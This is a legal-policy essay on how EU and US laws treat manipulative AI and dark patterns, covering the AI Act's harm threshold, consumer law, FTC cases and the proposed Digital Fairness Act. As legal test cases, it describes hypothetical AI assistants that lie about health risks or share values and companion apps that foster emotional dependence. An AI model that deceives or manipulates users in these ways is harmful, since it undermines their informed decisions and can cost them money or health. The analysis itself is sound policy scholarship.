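All five are necessary. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) adds that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. These guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

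The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. The Commission takes them to be techniques that are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy. Nobody has to intend this, so the ban could apply to a chatbot that learned guilt trips from human writing, or because manipulative answers earned better ratings in training. Recital 29, part of the Act's preamble, also includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. The Act can therefore cover open guilt trips and nagging, which accounts of manipulation as hidden influence leave out.

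Elements 2 to 4 together resemble the autonomy condition. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options and the risks and benefits of each. A minor influence on the decision is not enough. Element 4 also excludes people who would have made the same choice anyway, even if they based it on a false number. But the ban applies to systems, so a system that tells a scare story can still be banned when one user doesn't believe the story, if others are likely to.

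Under the Act, likely harm is enough, so a company can't defend itself by pointing to buyers who happened to escape it. No one has to intend the harm. It may also fall on someone other than the target, whereas the interest condition requires harm to the target. Suppose a trading assistant lies to a man so that he sells worthless shares to his neighbour. He makes money and she loses her savings. The interest condition isn't met, because the man is better off, but his neighbour's loss meets the Act's harm requirement.

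### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't mention informed decisions. According to the Commission, this is because these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions.

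This makes the damage to autonomy easier to prove, but not the harm. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. A regulator wouldn't have to show that the toy impaired a five-year-old's ability to make an informed decision about climbing. But the ban wouldn't apply if the toy used the same rewards to get her to tidy her room, because tidying is unlikely to do her significant harm.

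Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), since anyone can be lonely. Of the two bans, only Article 5(1)(a) could therefore cover a companion app that pressures lonely adults to keep talking.

### How the harm requirement changed

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 was narrower in most respects. The European Parliament broadened it in June 2023, and the final law mostly follows Parliament's wording. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes Parliament's amendments.

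| | Proposal, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | As in 2023 |
| Distortion of behaviour | The purpose of the technique | Its objective or its effect | As in 2023 |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
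| Probability of harm | Caused or likely | Caused or likely | Caused or reasonably likely |

Adding the word "significant" made the harm requirement stricter, but dropping "physical or psychological" made it broader, because purely financial losses can now count. The ban required harm from the start, and legislators later added an explicit test of autonomy, the requirement about informed decisions.

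Parliament also wanted an exemption for approved therapeutic uses with informed consent. Franklin and colleagues warned that a company might qualify just by mentioning therapy in its terms of service. The article in the final law has no such exemption, but under Recital 29 the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, such as those on explicit consent.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves both manipulation bans unchanged and adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, reported that the new bans were set to take effect on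 2 December 2026.

Neither new ban requires proof of significant harm. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons, which describe intimate material made without consent as itself sexual violence and abuse. So the EU can omit a harm threshold when it regards everything in a category as harmful. It is harder to say that all manipulation is harmful.

The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found that most member states taking part in a consultation saw no need to change the list of bans. This is weak evidence that the threshold works, because the consultation meeting took place in May 2025, three months after the bans began to apply, and the member states said they had little practical experience. The rules on enforcement were not due to apply until 2 August 2026.

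### What the Commission counts as significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission takes it to mean a significant adverse effect on physical or psychological health, or on financial and economic interests. Loss of autonomy is not on this list. To judge significance, regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, whether it adds to other harms, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort will usually not count as significant.

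Under Recital 29, harm can be significant even if it accumulates over time. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it. Regulators can act before the harm appears. However, a provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes that it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life that lead to depression.

The Commission's treatment of beneficial influence is close to the interest condition. It gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Quitting causes some stress and discomfort, but the Commission says the long-term health benefits outweigh this, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm. The Commission says the same of security training that tricks employees with fake phishing messages.

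Unlike the smoking chatbot, which is legal because of its results, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language can be legal because of how it treats its users. The Commission says that such an app is not manipulative at all if it is open about the techniques and users freely agree to them.

In another example, a well-being chatbot is meant to keep users healthy but gets some of them to exercise to excess without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. The Commission doesn't consider how many other users became fitter.

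### The four versions of the health assistant

| Version | Banned technique | Informed decision impaired | Significant harm | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) accurate evidence, useful drug | No | No | No | No |
| (b) exaggerated danger, useful drug | Yes | Yes | Unlikely on balance | Probably not |
| (c) exaggerated danger, useless supplement | Yes | Yes | Depends on the loss | Yes, if the loss is large enough |
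| (d) honest advice that turns out badly | No | No | Yes, but unforeseeable | No |

Version (c) may not meet the threshold. If the supplement costs €20 a month, the man loses €240 a year, and the Commission doesn't say how large a financial loss must be to count as significant. His blood pressure stays high, but the assistant didn't cause that, because he would have done nothing about it anyway. The case for significant harm is much stronger if he would otherwise have seen a doctor and started taking the drug. A regulator could look for such people among all the buyers, since the ban also covers systems that are reasonably likely to cause harm.

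Version (b) resembles the smoking chatbot, so the ban probably does not cover it, even though the assistant lied. But suppose a million men hear the false figure and a quarter of them take the drug only because of it. If the drug lowers the risk of stroke by three percentage points, about 7,500 of these 250,000 men avoid a stroke. If one in 1,000 has a severe reaction to the drug, 250 suffer serious harm.

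The smoking example suggests that a regulator should weigh the benefits against the harms, but in that example both fall on the same people. The well-being example suggests that foreseeable serious harm to some users is enough to meet the threshold, unless the provider took precautions. The wording of the article fits the second reading better, because it refers to harm to a person or group and doesn't mention benefits to others. A developer who relied on the average benefit would therefore be taking a legal risk.

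### Reasons for the threshold

The best argument for the threshold is that it keeps penalties proportionate. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives this as one reason for regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. Without a threshold, the same maximum fine would apply to a shopping assistant that falsely says it has only one pair of socks left and to one that persuades people to hand over their savings. Regulators could impose smaller fines for smaller wrongs, but the false claim about socks would still break one of the Act's most serious rules.

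The threshold does less to protect legitimate persuasion than its defenders might claim, because the other elements of the prohibition already protect honest persuasion. Version (a) is legal whatever happens to the man afterwards, because the assistant uses no banned technique. The threshold makes a difference only once a system has manipulated or deceived people and impaired their decisions, and it then protects manipulation that is trivial or helpful.

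Legal certainty is a weaker argument for the threshold. It assures companies that small harms won't bring the largest fines, but they still have to guess what "significant" means. The Commission says this requires a case-by-case assessment. A company can check whether its assistant quotes false figures much more easily than it can predict whether a regulator will consider a loss of €240 significant. A fixed sum would make the threshold clearer for financial losses, but not for anxiety or dependence.

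### Small losses and slow harms

The threshold may exclude a small loss to a very large number of people. Suppose an assistant misleads 10 million users into paying €3 each for nothing. Together they lose €30 million, but no individual loses much. The Commission counts the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". On that reading, a large number of victims can make a borderline case more serious but can't make a €3 loss significant.

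Slow harms are also difficult to prove. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers accumulated harm but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A therapy chatbot might reflect a user's low mood back at them for months, making it worse through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook adds that telling users they are talking to an AI system doesn't solve this, because they can become attached to it anyway.

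Krook is right that such harm is hard to prevent, but the main obstacle is showing that the chatbot caused it, not the wording of the threshold. A serious decline in mental health is plainly significant, though the loss of a job or a partner could also explain it. Lowering the threshold to "any harm" would not make the cause easier to establish. Regulators would benefit more from records of users' whole relationships with the chatbot and comparisons with similar people who used a different one.

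Franklin and colleagues object to the Act's focus on behaviour because an AI system might change what people want now and lead them to act harmfully much later, when nobody connects the two. They would also ban material distortion of preferences. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by including effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but the article still requires a decision and significant harm. If a recommender system has led someone to love gossip, a regulator would have to decide whether to judge the harm by their old preferences or their new ones.

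Their paper doesn't argue against the harm threshold, and it includes likely significant harm in its own definition of deception. Oddly, by this definition the assistant in (b) hasn't deceived the man if he is likely to benefit, even though it lies about his risk. It would be clearer to say that the assistant deceived him and leave the question of harm to a separate part of the law.

### Loss of autonomy without other damage

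The most basic objection to the threshold is that it doesn't fit the purpose of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and the Commission says it is to protect both autonomy and well-being. Yet the ban will usually not apply if someone loses control of a decision but suffers no harm to their health or finances.

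A chatbot might tell voters on election day that their candidate has withdrawn. People who then stay at home have lost control over an important decision, but their health and finances are unharmed. A regulator could argue that the voters suffered harm as a group, since the Commission accepts that individual harms can combine with wider harms to society. But the main types of harm the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, so the case would be uncertain.

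One can reply, as Sunstein does about manipulation generally, that the law should begin with the worst cases. A law can protect autonomy without punishing every violation of it, just as laws against theft don't cover every interference with property. This is a good reason to require serious damage, but not to require that the damage be to health or money. Tricking someone out of a vote seems more serious than tricking them out of €240.

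The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers some of these cases. It is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models, and it lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

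Under this definition, distorted beliefs can be enough, without proof that a particular person suffered significant harm. A developer would have to consider whether its model could help someone mislead voters, even if no voter lost money. But the definition leaves open when persuasion becomes distortion. A model that gives millions of voters sound arguments may change more votes than one that lies to them, though only the lying model seems to distort anything.

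The Code also concerns large-scale risks, so it offers little protection to a few thousand users whom one company's assistant misleads into small purchases. Those users must rely mainly on consumer law, which has no significant-harm threshold.

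## Harm and autonomy in consumer and dark pattern law

The European Union's general law on unfair selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The AI Act's ban on manipulation borrows much of its wording from this directive.

Under the general rule of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Material distortion, as in the AI Act, means impairing people's ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they choose. Separate rules cover misleading practices and aggressive ones, which impair freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence.

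The directive's stated purpose is to protect consumers' economic interests, yet authorities can stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the trader meant to mislead. In one case, a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for his contract. He used that date to time his cancellation and paid about €18 for days when he already had another provider. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that this was a misleading practice, even though it affected only him.

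The law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Because this is a legal standard, a regulator doesn't need a survey to apply it. In 2024 the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair this consumer's decisions, but a regulator must still show that the particular practice was likely to distort those decisions.

The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator only has to show that the trader used one of them. One is falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, which might cover the useless supplement in version (c), however little each buyer paid. Version (b) would probably be a misleading practice if a company used the assistant to sell the drug, because a false risk figure is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The company couldn't defend itself by showing that the drug helped,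 though it probably could under the AI Act.

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online intermediaries. Article 25 bars platforms such as social networks and marketplaces from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The Act's preamble calls such designs dark patterns, a term for interfaces that steer people into choices they wouldn't make if informed and unpressured. The preamble mentions that those choices can have negative consequences, but a design can violate Article 25 without causing any.

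In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly under this article. X had sold blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. The Commission said the badges exposed users to scams, but the misleading design was a breach whether or not a scam had succeeded.

### A subscription that some users are glad they kept

Suppose an AI language tutor costs €10 a month. Subscribing takes one click, but cancelling takes six screens, and on each one the tutor asks the user to reconsider. Of 1,000 users who start to cancel, 700 finish and 300 give up. All 1,000 would have left if cancelling had taken one click. Six months later, 100 of the 300 are studying again and are glad they stayed. The other 200 have not opened the app since and have wasted €60 each.

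Under the directive, keeping a product counts as a decision about it, and onerous barriers to ending a contract can be evidence of undue influence. A regulator would have to show that six screens are likely to stop an average consumer who wants to leave. The company could point to the 700 users who got through, but this wouldn't settle the matter, because the test isn't statistical. It couldn't rely on the 100 users who were glad they stayed, since they too would have left if leaving had been easier.

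Article 25 of the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to issue guidance on practices such as making a service harder to leave than to join. It probably wouldn't apply here, though, because a language tutor isn't an online platform and Article 25 excludes practices that the directive covers. The AI Act's ban probably wouldn't apply either, since €60 is unlikely to be significant harm.

### Unfairness in American law

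The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, can act against unfair and deceptive practices. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Of the laws discussed here, this test is the closest to the interest condition.

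The language tutor's 200 unhappy users lost 12,000 euros or dollars in total. The FTC says in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. Taking €3 from each of 10 million people could therefore count as substantial harm, although the AI Act might not cover it.

The company would say that people could avoid the loss, as 700 of them did. But the FTC's statement describes most unfairness cases as attempts to stop sellers from creating or exploiting obstacles to consumers' free decisions, not to second-guess those decisions. This test requires harm to interests, and impaired choice helps explain why the people harmed couldn't protect themselves.

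The glad users' gains count as a benefit. If the lessons were worth 90 to each of them, each gained 30 after paying 60, for a total of 3,000, far less than 12,000. If the lessons were worth 200 to each, the total gain would be 14,000, and the company could argue that its design did more good than harm. The FTC could answer that many of these users might also have stayed after an honest reminder.

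The test for deception is easier to meet than the test for unfairness. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Its 1983 policy statement says that injury exists if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, and that injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". On this view, a buyer who would have chosen differently is injured even if they are happy with the product.

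### Amazon Prime

A third American law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, deals directly with online subscriptions. It requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A seller who fails to do any of these breaks the law even if its customers are no worse off.

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 under both this law and its general powers, alleging that the company had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and obstructed cancellation. Amazon internally called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the FTC, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

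In September 2025, shortly before the trial, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the subscription law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The FTC could prove this from the order of the screens, without showing that anyone regretted joining. A few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The court therefore never decided whether the cancellation process had caused substantial injury.

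Harm mattered more when the parties decided who would get the refunds. People who had joined through the disputed screens qualified for automatic payments of up to $51 if they had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Those who had used somewhat more had to file a claim saying they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel. Someone who ordered parcels every week was probably getting value from Prime, however they had joined.

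The same approach would work for the language tutor. The company would have to simplify cancellation for everyone, but only people who had hardly used the app would automatically get a refund. Use is an imperfect measure, because someone might open the app five times just to look for the cancel button.

The FTC did prove substantial injury in an earlier case against Amazon. A federal court ruled in 2016 that the company had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made inside apps without permission. The injury included the charges and the time parents spent seeking refunds. European authorities didn't have to prove either kind of loss to get Amazon to agree in 2022, after consumer groups complained, to let Prime customers in the EU cancel in two clicks.

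### California's definition of a dark pattern

California's privacy law comes closest to the autonomy condition. It defines a dark pattern as an interface that has the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Agreement that a company gets through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The state's regulations require that declining be no harder than agreeing, and a company can violate them without intending to.

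In 2025 the carmaker Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle several alleged breaches of this law. One was that its website let people accept all advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them. The regulator didn't have to show what anyone lost by accepting.

This definition covers choices about personal data, so it wouldn't apply to cancelling the language tutor. It would apply if the tutor put six screens in front of users who wanted to stop it from selling their data. California's separate law on automatic renewals covers the subscription itself, and requires companies to let people who subscribed online cancel online, without further steps that obstruct or delay them.

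### An experiment on dark patterns

These laws assume that interface design can change what people choose. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They invented a data protection plan and told nearly 2,000 American adults that they had been signed up for it, with six months free and a monthly fee after that.

One group simply chose between accepting and declining. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including an "accept" button marked as recommended and a decline option that made people say they didn't want to protect their data. A third group also had to sit through timed screens about identity theft that they couldn't skip, and then answer a confusingly worded question.

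| Design | Accepted the plan | Increase over the plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

About 73% of the people who accepted under the aggressive design would have declined if given the plain choice (30.6 out of 41.9). The experiment doesn't show whether they would have been worse off with the plan, since some might have been glad of it after a data breach. But the researchers also varied the monthly fee between $2.99 and $8.99, and this made no reliable difference to how many accepted. People weighing a plan's value should be less willing to pay three times as much for it.

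The aggressive design annoyed people, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash, so a regulator who waited for complaints could miss mild dark patterns. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. Messages telling people to act immediately didn't increase acceptance, so an authority that presumes every listed dark pattern is effective will sometimes be wrong.

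### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's main rules and add new ones for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council could still change the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final version enters into force.

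Article 10 of the proposal contains its general ban on deceptive design. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that traders may not use an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate people, or that is likely to "otherwise" distort their economic behaviour to a material extent. The ban resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to any trader with an online interface, so it would cover the language tutor. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting behaviour, and neither part of the ban mentions loss.

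In its earlier public consultation, the Commission similarly described dark patterns as unfair design practices that can lead consumers to "take decisions they would not have taken otherwise", according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*.

A new blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. They include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), as well as fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

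The language tutor's six screens could well break the rule on reversing decisions. Separate subscription rules would require companies to let people cancel online in a few clicks, remind them before renewals, and turn a free trial into a paid plan only if they actively accept. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that breaking any of the new digital rules would be unfair in itself, so a regulator wouldn't have to show an effect on the average consumer.

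The rule on personalised pricing does include a harm test. If traders know with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, they could not use profiling to set prices in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm". The test makes sense here because a personalised price can also be a discount.

| Law | What an authority must show | Must it show loss? | Do the 100 glad users matter? |
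|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The barriers are likely to change an average consumer's decision | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A platform's design impairs free and informed decisions | No | No, and it probably doesn't apply |
| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Yes, actual or likely | Yes, as a benefit |
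| US online subscription law | There is no simple way to stop the charges | No | Only for refunds |
| California privacy law | The design substantially impairs autonomy, decision-making or choice | No | No, and it applies only to choices about data |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | The design is on the blacklist, or cancelling online isn't easy | No | No |

### Addictive features and AI agents

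The proposal is less strict about features that encourage compulsive use. Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would have to let users turn them off.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this as a clarification of how authorities already interpret the directive. The clarification matters for companion apps that send messages pleading with users not to log off. Even if such messages take up only a minute or so of users' time, as in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a regulator could argue that they distorted a decision the law protects.

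The proposal might also give lonely users more protection than the AI Act, which doesn't treat loneliness as a vulnerability. The proposal recognises vulnerability due to any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the move away from fixed categories such as age. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The gravity requirement may exclude milder forms of all three.

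Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for consumers, including AI agents. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), users would choose at the start whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. They could change this choice at any time. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose it and ask for confirmation, even if the user has given the agent full autonomy.

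Suppose an agent buys washing powder for a user who has chosen never to confirm anything. A shop pays the agent's provider €1 for each sale, and its powder is the cheapest. The user loses nothing, but the agent must still ask for confirmation. The rule protects the user's control over whose advice to rely on, and it would also reveal an offer that only looked like the cheapest. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover the investment app that moves a saver into an identical fund with a higher fee.

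### Criticisms of the proposal

Digital rights campaigners mainly criticize the off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that it leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them online. The Commission considered having attention-maximizing features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred having to opt in to such features.

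That figure is weak evidence about the general public, since people choose whether to answer a consultation. But the objection is consistent with evidence that many people never change defaults. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (How the EU wants to protect consumers online), warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal fears the same of the off switch, and that companies will use it as a defence when a feature is manipulative. The text could rule out that defence by stating that Article 10 still applies to features that users can turn off.

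In a policy brief from May, before the proposal, the DSA Observatory (2026) raised a more basic objection. It argued that existing EU laws deal with influences on particular choices but not with the underlying business models, which profit from users' time, attention and money. The off switch partly addresses this, because it covers a whole pattern of use. But a company that earns more the longer it holds users' attention would still have an incentive to invent features that the law doesn't mention.

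Businesses object for the opposite reason. German press publishers called the plans a "dangerous restriction" of their business models, according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In March, trade associations had already complained in DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the direction of the planned law contradicted the EU's promises to simplify its rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers 12 months short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet. This is a fair point about complicated services, but removing a false claim that a product is almost sold out shouldn't take a year.

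Several academics quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Digital rules; Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) think the law could improve both consumer protection and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but hasn't stopped it from spreading.

### Why lawmakers presume harm from the technique

Most of these laws let an authority act without showing that a particular customer was worse off, because lawmakers already decided when they wrote the rule that the technique usually does damage. The Commission's proposal, for example, begins with risks to people's economic interests and their mental and physical well-being. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time.

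This saves a regulator a great deal of work. Counting the six screens takes a few minutes, while proving harm from them would mean finding the 300 users who gave up and asking each one whether the lessons were worth €10 a month.

The presumption is strongest for techniques that work mainly against people's stated wishes. Obstacles to cancelling affect only people who have already tried to leave. The company may be right that some of them will change their minds, but it could send them a good offer or let them pause the subscription instead. If the 100 glad users had cancelled in one click, they could have come back just as easily. A ban on the obstacles would therefore do them little harm, and it would save the other 200 users €60 each.

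The presumption is weaker for techniques that many people enjoy or benefit from, and the proposal relies on it less in those cases. It bans fake notifications outright, allows autoplay but lets people turn it off, and restricts personalised pricing only where harm is reasonably likely.

Presuming harm can still give the wrong result. Suppose a man who wants to stop smoking sets an app to make it hard for him to abandon the programme. If he tries to leave in a weak moment, the app prompts him three times to reconsider. A blacklist that bans repeated attempts to reverse people's decisions might prohibit the prompts he asked for. An exception for people who request such obstacles in advance would solve the problem, but companies would then have a reason to hide the request in their terms of service.

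A ban without a harm test doesn't commit lawmakers to the autonomy condition. Someone who defines manipulation by the harm a tactic typically does could support the same blacklist, because people typically lose money or time to the listed tactics. The two views would conflict over a design that reliably impaired people's choices but left them better off. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the blacklist was meant to protect people's money or their control over their decisions.
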